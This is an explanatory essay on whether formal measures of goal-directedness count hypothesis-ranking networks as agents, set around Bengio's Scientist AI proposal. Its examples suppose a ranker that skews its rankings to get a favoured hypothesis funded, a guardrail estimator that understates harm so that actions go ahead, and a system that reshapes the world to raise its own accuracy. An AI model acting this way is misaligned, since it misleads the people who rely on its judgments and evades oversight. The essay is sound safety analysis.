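# Do formal measures of goal-directedness count networks that rank hypotheses as agents?

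## What does a hypothesis ranker do, and why ask whether it has goals?

A hypothesis ranker is a neural network that takes in evidence and scores or orders the candidate explanations for it. Scientists already use small ones. For example, the network in *Extending Evidence Accumulation Models to Bounded Continuous Self-report Data* (2026) takes data from a psychology study and outputs only the probability of each competing model of how the participants arrived at their answers.

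Some AI safety researchers want to build far more capable systems of this kind. They think the worst risks from advanced AI come from agents, meaning systems that act in pursuit of goals, and that a system that only judges explanations need not be an agent. Their argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that the ranker has no goals, which is hard to check.

Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several ways to check whether a system has goals. On the intentional stance, a system counts as an agent if describing it as believing and wanting things helps to predict what it does. The agents-and-devices comparison tests whether a goal or a plain input-output rule better explains the system's behaviour. Under the causal definition, an agent is a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how much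 better than chance an assumed goal predicts the behaviour. Hardly anyone has applied these measures to hypothesis rankers, so a verdict mostly has to come from working through the definitions.

### How a network learns to score explanations

The standard for scoring an explanation is Bayes' rule. It multiplies the prior (the probability of the explanation before seeing the evidence) by the likelihood (the probability of the evidence if the explanation is true). Dividing this product by the sum of these products over all the explanations gives the posterior, the probability of the explanation given the evidence.

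*Cognitive biases as Bayesian probability weighting in context* uses a classic example in which 85% of urns are green and 15% are blue. In blue urns, 80% of the balls are blue, compared with 20% in green urns. Someone picks an urn without looking and draws a blue ball. The posterior probability that the urn is blue is 0.15 × 0.8 divided by (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2), or about 0.41. Although a draw from a blue urn is four times as likely to produce a blue ball as a draw from a green urn, the chosen urn is still more likely to be green because most urns are green. If half the urns had been blue, this probability would have been 0.8.

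Urns are easy because each one fixes the chance of a blue ball, but most explanations leave many variables unstated. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of wet grass. The probability of wet grass given rain is simple, but the probability of rain given wet grass requires a sum over every other kind of weather and over whether somebody turned on the sprinklers. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of unstated variables. Statisticians have the same problem when they compare models. For a model M with adjustable parameters θ and data y, the likelihood is an average over all parameter settings, P(y | M) = ∫ P(θ | M) P(y | θ, M) dθ, and for most interesting models nobody can work out that integral exactly. Sampling methods can approximate it, but they are slow and have to start again for each new dataset.

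A network avoids this problem by training on simulated datasets. In the most direct method that *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency* (Kucharský, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) describes, a program draws a model from the prior, draws parameters for it and simulates a dataset. The network receives only the dataset and outputs a probability for each model. Training then adjusts the network to raise the logarithm of the probability it gave to the model that generated the data. After enough rounds, the network can output these probabilities for a new dataset in one pass, without anyone computing the integral. This is called amortized inference because almost all the computation happens during training.

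We have good reason to expect the result to resemble the posterior. In *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) study networks that predict missing labels in tables of data, a task closely related to ranking. They prove that a network's average loss equals that of the exact Bayesian answer plus a measure of the distance between the network's answer and the Bayesian one, which is zero only where the two agree. In their experiments, a trained network very closely matched a large, computationally intensive sampling run.

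### How the learned criterion can differ from the posterior

The proof describes the best possible network, but training produces a different one. A trained ranker's learned criterion is the quantity by which it actually orders explanations, which may or may not be the posterior.

Some of the gap comes from limited training. According to *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision* (2026), realistic budgets usually produce a network that is only good enough and differs systematically from the exact answer. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) adds that many networks can fit the same training data equally well and still predict very differently on new data. Hülskamp and colleagues measured how often separately trained copies of a network disagreed about the most likely answer. For one of the architectures they tested, increasing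 the number of training datasets beyond roughly ten thousand reduced that rate only from 9.1% to 7.6%. The disagreements were concentrated in a small share of inputs, plausibly those that were rare in training.

The gap can be much larger when the evidence is unlike anything in the simulations. A sampling method that converges returns the posterior for the assumed model, even if that model is poor. A network has no such guarantee, and *BayesFlow 2* (2026) warns that its output may then reflect the training data and the network's built-in tendencies rather than any coherent Bayesian update. Kucharský and colleagues saw this in networks that output model probabilities directly. When comparing two simple models, the networks judged the relative support fairly well on data like the simulations but badly on data outside their range. When comparing a harder pair, which modeled how people tell words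 from non-words, the direct method did no better than chance even on its own simulated data.

Limited computing power may also bias the criterion. Bengio and colleagues expected in 2025 that an approximate system would favour theories that need little computation, much as a chemist uses chemical rules of thumb where quantum physics would be more exact but unworkable.

Language models used as rankers give scores that are further from the posterior, since they weren't trained on simulated cases with known answers. Rajwal, Das and Ghosal (2026), in *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?*, took 1,323 scientific papers and mixed each paper's actual hypothesis with fifteen wrong ones. They scored each candidate by how predictable its wording was to a language model given the background and the research question. Pooled over seven models and two versions of the score, the right hypothesis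 came first 33.0% of the time, compared with 16.6% when they asked GPT-5 for a ranking and about 6% for a blind guess. Hypotheses with more predictable wording were evidently more likely to be right, but predictability is not the same quantity as the probability of being right.

Other substitutes are cruder, such as an answer's position or length. Across the judge models in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for networks that grade answers, the answer shown first had an advantage even when the models were asked which answer was more truthful. When human graders called a tie but the judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. A network can therefore appear to judge truth while partly tracking position and length. These judges were general-purpose models working from a prompt, so a purpose-built ranker might not learn the same biases.

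### The Scientist AI

The main design that depends on a hypothesis ranker having no goals is the Scientist AI, proposed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and collaborators, many of them now at the research organisation LawZero. The February 2025 version has a world model, which generates causal theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which takes a question and a candidate answer and returns the answer's probability, averaged over the theories. *The Scientist AI*, an overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), describes the parts as a generator, which explores hypotheses and arguments, and an estimator, which estimates their probability. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), instead describes an Explainer and a Predictor. It adds a Scaffold, ordinary code that selects which outputs to release,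 and a Guardrail, which holds back an output if the predicted harm is too high.

The estimator is the hypothesis ranker in this arrangement, and the scheme depends almost entirely on it. Fornasiere and colleagues would let the generator produce misleading or even self-serving arguments, provided that the estimator judges them neutrally. They liken the pair to an untrusted prover and a trusted verifier in the theory of mathematical proof. A biased estimator would let the generator's bad arguments through, and the guardrail would fail too, because it gets its probabilities of harm from the estimator.

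Why think that the estimator would be neutral? The answer starts from an account of agency with three pillars, each a matter of degree:

- Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display weights, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code.
- Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome in the environment to another, all else being equal. A chess engine has it because it prefers winning to losing.
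- Intelligence covers learning, memory and the ability to reason from what one knows.

Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that a system needs intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness to pose a risk of escaping human control. The Scientist AI design keeps the intelligence, narrows the affordances and aims to eliminate the goal-directedness. But any system that people use must have some affordances. Bengio and colleagues grant that even a machine that only answers questions affects the world, because people act on its answers. The safety argument therefore depends mostly on eliminating goal-directedness.

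The argument here is mostly verbal, and the 2025 paper makes it without equations. Fornasiere and colleagues hold that a classifier trained on log likelihood has no goal. They rely on consequence invariance, which means that the training process gives the network no feedback about the effects of its outputs. Bengio and colleagues have since proved, under stated assumptions, that this kind of training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. All of this work concerns the training process and what it should produce. None of it measures a finished network, which a formal measure of goal-directedness could in principle do.

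### Two explanations and a laboratory

A small example makes the measures easier to compare. Exactly one of two explanations, A and B, is true, and each is true half the time. A test comes back positive with probability 0.8 if A is true and 0.2 if B is true. The posterior probability of A is therefore 0.8 after a positive result, and that of B is 0.8 after a negative result. A ranker takes the result as input and ranks one explanation first, and a laboratory funds that explanation.

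Real networks come close to this. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a language model to predict which of two ideas for a research goal would do better on a benchmark. The model was right 77.1% of the time, and the researchers suggest using such models to shortlist ideas worth implementing.

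A *policy* is the rule, possibly random, that a system uses to turn inputs into outputs. The ranker has four possible non-random policies.

| Policy | Explanation placed first is true | Laboratory funds A |
|---|---|---|
| A after a positive result, B after a negative one | 80% | 50% |
| B after a positive result, A after a negative one | 20% | 50% |
| Always A | 50% | 100% |
| Always B | 50% | 0% |

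A *utility function* assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. If the number is 1 when the explanation placed first is true and 0 otherwise, the best policy is to follow the evidence, with an expected utility of 0.8. If it is 1 when the laboratory funds A, the best policy is always to put A first. A utility function can also combine the two, giving 1 when the explanation placed first is true plus a bonus w whenever the laboratory funds A. After a negative result, putting B first then has an expected utility of 0.8 and putting A first has 0.2 + w, so the bonus changes the ranking only if w is above 0.6.

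A *proper scoring rule*, such as the logarithmic score, gives the best expected score for reporting the true probability. If the true probability of A after a positive result is 0.8 and a ranker reports q, its expected logarithmic score is 0.8 ln q + 0.2 ln(1 − q), which is about −0.50 at q = 0.8, −0.54 at 0.9 and −0.69 at 0.5. A score equal to the probability placed on the truth would not be proper, because its expected value, 0.2 + 0.6q, is highest at q = 1 and so rewards false certainty. The explanations keep the same order under either rule, and a ranker can badly exaggerate its probabilities and still rank perfectly.

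A *causal graph* draws an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. Here the arrows run from the true explanation to the test result, then to the ranking, then to the funding. Funding is a downstream variable, meaning that the ranker's output can affect it. An *intervention* sets a variable by hand and cuts the arrows into it. If a clerk overwrites the ranking so that A always comes first, the money goes to A, but A is still true only half the time. By contrast, learning that an evidence-following ranker put A first raises the probability of A to 0.8. The Scientist AI uses this difference in training, where, as *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) explains, the Predictor answers questions that treat its own output as an intervention and not as evidence.

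### What the ranker might be pursuing

Someone who says this ranker has a goal could mean that it pursues accuracy, its own learned criterion, or some result in the world. These are not equally alarming, so a measure that did not distinguish between them would be of little use to a designer.

The serious case is an outcome goal, meaning one about what happens once people use the outputs. A ranker with the goal of getting hypothesis A funded puts A first even after a negative result, when A is 80% likely to be false. The problem gets worse with intelligence, because a ranker with a better model of the laboratory can steer it more effectively. In a guardrail, the equivalent would be an estimator that understates the harm of certain actions so that they go ahead.

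A faulty learned criterion mostly causes ordinary mistakes. If the ranker favours longer explanations, the laboratory wastes money whenever the longer explanation is false, but the ranker isn't making those errors to influence the funding. Bengio and colleagues exclude such honest, uncoordinated errors from their safety argument. However, a faulty criterion can produce the same rankings as a goal. If A is always the longer explanation, a ranker that goes by length alone always puts A first, just as a ranker with the goal of funding A would.

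An accuracy goal concerns only how well the outputs match the truth or the posterior. It seems harmless for a single question whose answer is already settled, because the ranker can do no better than follow the evidence. It is no longer harmless when it extends over time. Bengio and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that a system maximising its long-term accuracy might do well to make the world more predictable. Future accuracy is a downstream variable, so maximising it is an outcome goal. A similar problem arises if the output helps to make itself true. Suppose the laboratory declares whichever explanation it funded to be confirmed, and the ranker's grade depends on that declaration. Both orders then get the top grade, and accuracy gives no reason to choose one over the other. Fornasiere and colleagues would train the estimator only on hypothetical questions, such as "how probable is this event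 if your answer is q?", for many values of q. They describe evaluating such questions accurately as an open problem.

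## Does it help to describe the ranker as believing and wanting things?

Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) describes three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, you work out what the system is made of and apply the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot on a hot burner. From the design stance, you ignore the physical details and assume that the system will work as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, although the prediction may fail if the clock is damaged. From the intentional stance, you treat the system as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

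Dennett counts a system as a believer in the fullest sense if the intentional stance reliably predicts a great deal of its behaviour. Whether the stance does this for a given system is an empirical question. In the same way, if astrology had predicted some people's lives, we could have called those people astrological systems, but as far as anyone knows there are none.

It helps to describe many things as believing and wanting. Dennett says a chess computer won't take your knight because it knows it would then lose its rook, and a thermostat turns off the boiler once it believes the room is warm enough. He thought this strategy worked even on clams and lightning.

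Describing the chess computer this way is much more useful than describing the thermostat this way, though. The rule "turn the boiler off at 20 degrees" predicts everything about the thermostat that the belief and the desire do. The equivalent rule for the chess computer is a program too long for anyone to run in their head, yet a decent player can predict many of its moves by looking for good ones. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* bases a condition on a difference of this kind, requiring that talk of belief and desire unify behaviour that no single mechanism accounts for. An animal meets this condition if it seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells. A simple thermostat would seem to fail it, because one mechanism is behind all its switching.

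### "It wants to be right" and "it computes the posterior"

In the laboratory example, the ranker has seen the test result, so it ought to give a probability of 0.8 to the explanation the result supports. Its purpose is to identify the true explanation, so it ought to want to be right. The intentional stance therefore predicts that it will rank A first after a positive result and B first after a negative one. These predictions are always correct if the ranker follows the evidence.

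Someone using the design stance predicts that the ranker will compute the posterior and sort the explanations by it. This prediction is also correct every time, and for the same reason. Someone using the intentional stance has to work out the posterior first, as the ranker's belief, and the desire to be right then adds only the instruction to report it. The desire does affect the prediction, since a ranker that wanted to be wrong would reverse the order, but the words "highest probability first" specify the order equally well.

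Whether the ranker counts as a believer depends on which alternative the intentional stance must outperform. The intentional stance predicts the ranker's output much better than the physical stance, because nobody could predict a ranking by following the currents in a processor, but it does no better than the design stance. Dennett's own wording requires only that the strategy work well, and by that standard both the ranker and a thermostat would count as believers.

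Even on this generous verdict, the ranker's desire is rather limited. We can predict its rankings by assuming a goal of accuracy, with no assumptions about funding. We don't have to trace what the laboratory will do with the ranking, whereas a player predicting the chess computer has to trace what would happen after each move.

The ranker's mistakes don't help us choose between the two descriptions. Suppose it ranks longer explanations too high, so that both descriptions sometimes fail. Dennett allows false beliefs but requires a special story behind each one, and here the story might be that the ranker learned from its training data to associate length with truth. The other description needs a similar repair: the ranker sorts by a learned criterion that mixes probability with length. The two repaired descriptions again make the same predictions.

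### Beliefs without a goal

Another approach is to assume that we already know how the system works and look for a consistent way to assign meanings to its internal states, instead of comparing predictions.

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, start with a machine, which has a set of states, a set of inputs and a rule, possibly random, for moving from one state to the next. An interpretation adds two things. The first is a model, which gives the probability φ(s | h) of each input s under each hypothesis h. The second is an interpretation map, which assigns each state y a probability distribution ψ(h | y) over the hypotheses. This distribution plays the part of the machine's belief. When the true hypothesis stays fixed, the interpretation is consistent if the following holds whenever input s can move the machine from state y to state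 y′:

ψ(h | y) φ(s | h) = ψ(s | y) ψ(h | y′)

Here ψ(s | y) is the probability of the input s according to the belief in state y. The equation is Bayes' rule, with the old state giving the prior and the new state the posterior.

One of their examples is a counter that goes up by one for each +1 input and down by one for each −1. It has a consistent interpretation as a reasoner working out which of two coins is producing the inputs, where the first coin gives +1 75% of the time and the second 25%. At a count of zero, the reasoner gives each coin a probability of 0.5. If a +1 arrives, the left side of the equation for the first coin is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. The probability of the input is 0.5, so the belief in the first coin at a count of one has to be 0.375 / 0.5 = 0.75. At a count of two it is 0.9. If the coins had biases of 80% and 20%, the same counter would work for the laboratory, with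 a belief in A of 0.8 after one positive result and about 0.94 after two.

The definition mentions no goal and no action, so a ranker that computes the posterior has beliefs on this account but no desires. This is little reassurance to designers who want a non-agentic ranker, because the definition cannot attribute a goal to any system. Suppose a ranker's internal states track the evidence perfectly, but its outputs always favour A because it wants A funded. The definition would attribute the same beliefs to this ranker and would not capture its goal.

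Consistent beliefs don't have to be true, either. Virgo and colleagues look only at the machine's internal workings, so they would still attribute beliefs about coins to the counter even if the world had no coins.

The definition also requires exact Bayesian updating, which trained networks only approximate, but this is hardly an obstacle for many rankers. A typical ranker receives all the evidence at once, answers, and starts afresh on the next question. The general version of the definition covers this case because it lets the hidden fact change between inputs. If such a ranker reports 0.9 for A after a positive result and 0.1 after a negative one, its reports are exact posteriors under a model in which the test is right 90% of the time. A suitable model exists for any other reports too, because multiplying any set of input frequencies by the ranker's reported probabilities gives a joint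 distribution for which those reports are exactly right. So every ranker of this kind has consistent beliefs, even if they are inaccurate.

The condition is harder to meet when evidence arrives one piece at a time. Suppose a ranker moves from 0.5 to 0.8 after one positive result and stays at 0.8 after a second. If the true explanation is fixed and the results are independent runs of the same test, these reports are inconsistent under any model that allows positive results, because if the second result carried no information about A and B, the first didn't either.

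### Beliefs with a goal

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, argue that a Bayesian reasoner of this sort is not an agent, because it has no goal and no actions to pursue one. They add both by using a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of acting without seeing the whole situation. A POMDP consists of hidden states, actions, observations, the probabilities that connect them, and a reward for each combination of hidden state and action. Solving it means finding the rule for choosing actions based on beliefs that earns the highest expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

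Biehl and Virgo say that a system solves a POMDP if it meets two conditions. First, its internal states must have a consistent interpretation as beliefs about the hidden state. Second, its output in every internal state m must be the best action for the belief ψ(m) assigned to that state. Formally, ω(m) = π\*(ψ(m)), where ω gives the output and π\* is the optimal rule. They call the system and the POMDP together an agent.

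Their example comes from a problem that the operations researcher Edward Sondik solved in 1978. The machine's state is a number between 0 and 1 that stands for the probability of the first of two hidden states. The machine gives one output when the number is below 0.1188 and the other when it is higher. Those outputs are optimal for Sondik's rewards, so the machine qualifies, even though it never receives the rewards, which exist only in the interpretation.

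The laboratory's ranker also fits this definition if we count its ranking as an action. Suppose the hidden state is the true explanation, drawn afresh for each question, and the reward is 1 when the ranker puts that explanation first. Following the evidence is optimal for this reward, so the ranker is an agent with an accuracy goal. If we instead treat the ranking as a readout and allow only one possible action, Biehl and Virgo's definition of consistent belief reduces to the 2021 one. The network can then still be described as a reasoner, but the goal no longer explains anything it does.

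The goal isn't unique either. We could give the reward when the laboratory funds the true explanation, which is an outcome goal, and the best rankings would be the same. They also wouldn't change if we added a bonus of less than 0.6 for funding A, so we can consistently interpret the ranker as mildly preferring that A get the money. The range of bonuses that leave the rankings unchanged would be smaller if the probabilities were closer. If B had a probability of only 0.55, any bonus above 0.1 would move A to the top.

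McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, go further and combine belief and desire in a single object. They consider only how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs, not its internal states. They imagine a *teleo-environment*, which receives the system's actions, sends back inputs and, at each step, may or may not produce a success signal that the system cannot see. The system's supposed goal is to make success happen at least once. If no other behaviour would be more likely to achieve this than the system's own, the teleo-environment is a permissible description of what the system believes and wants. Beliefs cannot be attributed without a goal, because every teleo-environment includes a success condition.

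The attributed beliefs update by Bayes' rule on what the system has seen and done and, unusually, on the assumption that it has not yet succeeded. McGregor and colleagues call this value-laden filtering. Suppose a first step either succeeds and leads to situation X, or fails and leads to situation Y, and the system can't tell which happened. Action 1 brings success in X, and action 2 brings it in Y. Even if X has a probability of 0.9, the system should choose action 2, because in X it has already succeeded and its next action doesn't matter.

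If a ranker answers the same question twice and success means putting the true explanation first at least once, the best plan is to put A first in one answer and B first in the other, which is certain to succeed. A ranker that puts the more probable explanation first both times succeeds only 80% of the time, so this goal doesn't fit it. If only one ranking counts, a ranker that follows the posterior does fit the framework, with accuracy as its goal.

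A ranker that picks its answer at random in proportion to the posterior does not fit that goal. After a positive result, it would put A first 80% of the time and be right in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, of cases. If it always put A first after a positive result, it would be right in 80% of cases.

### Would a trivial goal do?

All three formal accounts allow the attribution that a designer would expect for a ranker that computes the posterior, but they also allow attributions with much less content.

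| Account | An attribution that fits the ranker | A trivial one that also fits |
|---|---|---|
| Virgo and colleagues | Beliefs equal to the posterior, with no goal | The same belief in every state |
| Biehl and Virgo | Posterior beliefs and a reward for putting the truth first | Posterior beliefs and a reward that is always zero |
| McGregor and colleagues | An environment that signals success when the truth comes first | An environment that never signals success |

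The trivial goals fit the ranker's behaviour because they make every action equally good. If the reward is always zero, any choice the ranker makes counts as optimal. Any choice is also optimal in an environment where success is impossible, since every behaviour has a success probability of zero.

Accepting a goal only if the system's behaviour is the one best way to achieve it excludes the trivial goals in the table but doesn't solve the problem. A companion paper by the same researchers, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), proves that every deterministic behaviour is uniquely optimal for some goal. The proof uses an environment that has a 3/4 chance of signalling success at each step until the system deviates from its actual behaviour. After that, it never signals success again. A system that never deviates is therefore certain to succeed eventually, while any other behaviour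 has some chance of never succeeding.

For a ranker, this is the goal of producing exactly the rankings it produces. A ranker that follows the evidence has such a goal, and so does one that always puts A first or one that reverses the evidence. By this standard, having a goal means only that the ranker doesn't choose at random.

The framework of McGregor and colleagues can identify which attributions are permissible, but not which are better or more natural. They regard that distinction as a crucial part of Dennett's idea that they have yet to capture, and suspect that it depends on the limits on a real system's memory and computation. The agents-and-devices comparison and MEG both offer ways to grade attributions.

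### Is the goal only in the eye of the observer?

If so many attributions fit, a critic can say that the goal belongs to the observer and not to the ranker. Dennett answers in *True Believers* that belief is objective, though we can detect it only by adopting the intentional strategy and seeing how well it works. He imagines a Martian who charts the physical paths of everything on Earth, and an Earthling who predicts the same events from people's beliefs and desires. The Earthling's success would look like a miracle to anyone without the intentional strategy, but Dennett says it succeeds because human affairs contain patterns that persist through many kinds of physical disturbance.

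Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, compares beliefs to centres of gravity. He calls a centre of gravity real because it is a good abstract object, even though nobody can find one by taking something apart. He contrasts it with the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he has ever lost, which is equally well defined but useless. Gładziejewski (2025) explains in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest image* that the test of a pattern is whether it lets us compress the data.

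By that test, there is a real pattern in the rankings. "It sorts by the posterior" replaces a list of thousands of separate answers, and it would still hold if engineers trained a different network to do the same job. But adding "because it wants to be right" doesn't shorten the description. Dennett's reply therefore supports the claim that the ranker tracks the evidence, and perhaps that it has beliefs, but not that it has a separate desire. The reply would better support ascribing a desire to a ranker with a strong outcome goal. If a ranker favoured one laboratory's hypotheses across many subjects, sometimes by overrating them and sometimes by underrating their rivals, "it wants that laboratory funded" could shorten the description considerably, and so describe a real pattern.

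Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) make a stronger version of this objection in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to future work. They start from a common account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a choice that the system itself does not determine, and they call a set of such choices a reference frame. For example, we can say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has that temperature as its goal, or that a rock aims to roll downhill. The same problem arises when inferring rewards from behaviour, where it is well known that a reward of zero is compatible with anything a system does.

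All four choices arise for the ranker:

- The boundary could enclose the network alone or the network together with the laboratory. The first produces rankings and the second spends money.
- Whether the ranker is the source of an action depends on which variables we include in the causal model. If we leave out the funding, the ranking has no effect on it in the model.
- Whether its goal is meaningful depends on a rule for excluding empty goals, such as the goal of producing exactly the rankings that it does produce.
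- A frozen network always gives the same answer to the same input. We can call it adaptive because its answers vary with the evidence, or non-adaptive because the rule behind them never changes.

This shows that we have to choose a frame before we can get an answer, but not that all frames are equally good. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, and we can still measure it once we have chosen one. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but they also suggest that predictive or explanatory power might guide it, which brings back something close to Dennett's test.

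A designer worried about outcome goals has a further reason to prefer a frame that draws the boundary around the network, keeps the funding outside it but still in the model, and considers only goals about the funding. In this frame, a ranker that follows the evidence in the laboratory example shows no sign of wanting A funded, but a ranker with a bonus of 0.5 for funding A would produce exactly the same rankings.

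## Is a goal or an input-output rule the better explanation of its rankings?

Since many goals fit any set of rankings, a useful measure has to grade them. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) does this with Bayes' rule. You can describe any system as an agent, by naming the goal it pursues, or as a device, by stating its input-output rule directly. The method compares how well the two descriptions explain what the system did. The result is a probability, which Orseau and colleagues call subjective because it depends on the observer's prior assumptions.

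### How the comparison works

The observer records a series of inputs x and outputs y. For the device side, the observer lists the rules under consideration, gives each rule d a prior weight w_d, and averages the probabilities that the rules give to the recorded outputs:

M_d(y | x) = Σ w_d · d(y | x)

The agent side needs a list of goals, each of them a utility function u, and a model of the environment. For each goal, the observer works out the best action in every situation. Real agents make mistakes, so the model agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks one of the others at random. Nobody knows ε in advance, so Orseau and colleagues average over every value from 0 to 1. If each choice has one best action and one alternative, and the system takes the best action k times out of T, the average is

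π_u(y | x) = 1 / [(T + 1) · C(T, k)]

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of T. A weighted average over the goals, M_g(y | x) = Σ w_u · π_u(y | x), completes the agent side. Agents and devices each start with a probability of one half, so Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | x, y) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

The probability of any long series of outputs is tiny, so it is easier to compare negative log likelihoods, which are the natural logarithms of these probabilities with the sign reversed. They are measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. The description with the lower value is better, and each nat of difference multiplies the odds in its favor by about 2.7.

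### The triangle and the balloons

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four balloons. The agent explanation had four possible goals, one for reaching each balloon. The device explanation used rules that could react only to the triangle's last move and the kind of cell directly ahead, which makes 24 possible situations.

| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent |
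|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Roundabout route to a balloon | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Following the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The results mostly match intuition. The straight path favours "agent" by odds of more than 900 to 1. The roundabout route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but it still looks more like the work of an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach through simple reactions.

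The verdicts depend on what the observer put on the two lists, though. The wall-following triangle could be described as having the goal of avoiding walls, but that was not one of the four goals on the list. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. An agent with a single fixed goal explained this badly, at 92.1 nats against 64.5 for the device. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals, the figure for an agent fell to 30.3 nats and the verdict changed from device to agent.

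The method also assumes that one of the two descriptions is right. For 100 random moves, it gives "device" a probability of 0.92, even though assigning equal probability to each of the four directions would encode the moves in 138.6 nats, fewer than either description requires.

The method doesn't require an agent to plan. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's policy network, which plays the board game Go well even without searching through future moves. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a huge list of weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short. A trained ranker also consists of a huge list of weights and answers without searching. Unlike AlphaGo's network, however, a good ranker can be described by a short input-output rule, which is to put the most probable explanation first.

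### A hundred correct rankings

Nobody seems to have published this comparison for a hypothesis ranker, but the formulas are easy to apply. For example, the laboratory could use a finer test with 20 distinct results, half favouring explanation A and half favouring B. The ranker would see each result five times and always put the better supported explanation first.

Suppose the network's goal is to put the true explanation first. Then it took the best action all 100 times, and describing it as an agent takes ln 101 = 4.6 nats, plus the nats needed to name the goal. The 4.6 nats are needed because the average over ε includes agents that make many mistakes.

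The input-output rule for the device is the same kind as in the grid, a lookup table that estimates a separate probability for each test result. Five identical answers to one result have an average probability of 1/6, so the table takes 20 ln 6 = 35.8 nats. "Agent" is the better explanation unless naming the goal takes more than 31.2 nats, or 45 bits.

This mostly reflects how poor the lookup table is. It has to learn the answer to each result from scratch. A table of fixed answers with one shared error rate would cost at most 18.5 nats, of which 13.9 pay for the 20 entries. Orseau and colleagues also allow, in principle, any rule that a computer can run, and "apply Bayes' rule and sort" is such a rule. With the same allowance for errors it costs 4.6 nats plus its own prior cost. The likelihoods then cancel:

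P(agent) / P(device) ≈ w_goal / w_rule

The result now depends only on the ratio of the two prior weights. "It wants to be right" and "it computes the posterior" are tied, as they were under the intentional stance, and more data won't change that. After 1,000 correct rankings, both descriptions take 6.9 nats.

The comparison is more informative about which goal the ranker could have. If its only goal were to get A funded, it would have taken the best action in only 50 of the 100 cases. Describing the rankings with that goal takes 71.4 nats, slightly more than treating each one as a coin toss, and the odds favor the accuracy goal by about 10²⁹ to 1. A designer can therefore rule out this outcome goal without settling whether the ranker is an agent.

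A preference for funding A that is too mild to change any ranking is harder to exclude, because only the prior makes it less probable. If the prior halves a goal's probability for each extra bit needed to state it, a preference that takes 20 extra bits is about a million times less probable.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise this problem for measures of goals in general. They ask how anyone could tell a goal, such as winning a tennis match, from the same goal with an added condition, such as winning by a certain margin. A prior that favours short goals would select the first, but that prior is the observer's convention, and no ranking supports it.

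### Twenty departures from the posterior

If 20 of the 100 rankings put the less probable explanation first, Bayes' rule with random error takes ln 101 + ln C(100, 20) = 52.3 nats to describe the rankings. Of these, 47.7 nats specify which 20 rankings are the exceptions. A goal that makes all 100 rankings optimal doesn't need this list of exceptions, so it is a better explanation than Bayes' rule with random error if we can state it in under 47.7 nats (about 69 bits).

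Suppose the ranker departs from the more probable hypothesis only on four test results that slightly favour B, giving it a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, and that it always puts A first on these. A ranker that values accuracy but gets a bonus of 0.2 for putting A first when the laboratory funds A would do exactly this. It puts A first whenever the probability of A plus 0.2 exceeds the probability of B, which means whenever A's probability is above 0.4.

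This stops looking like good evidence for an outcome goal once we try to write better devices. The table leaves out the lengths of the statements of Bayes' rule and the accuracy goal, which we can take to be about equal.

| Description of the 100 rankings | Cost in nats |
|---|---|
| Bayes' rule with random error | 52.3 |
| Lookup table | 35.8 |
| Bayes' rule with a list of the four exceptional results | 16.1 |
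| Bayes' rule with a prior of 0.6 for A instead of 0.5 | 4.6, plus the cost of one number |
| Accuracy goal with a bonus of 0.2 for funding A | 4.6, plus the cost of one number and of naming the funding |

Even the lookup table is a better explanation than random error here, because the ranker gives the same answer each time it sees the same result. Listing the exceptions takes 11.5 nats, since there are 4,845 ways to choose four results out of 20. For the bonus to be a better explanation than the list, we would have to state it in under 11.5 nats, not 47.7.

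The wrong prior explains the rankings at least as well as the bonus does. It multiplies the odds on A by 1.5, which puts A first exactly when A's correct probability is above 0.4. Both descriptions give the same ranking for every possible test result, and the wrong-prior description is probably a little shorter because it doesn't mention funding.

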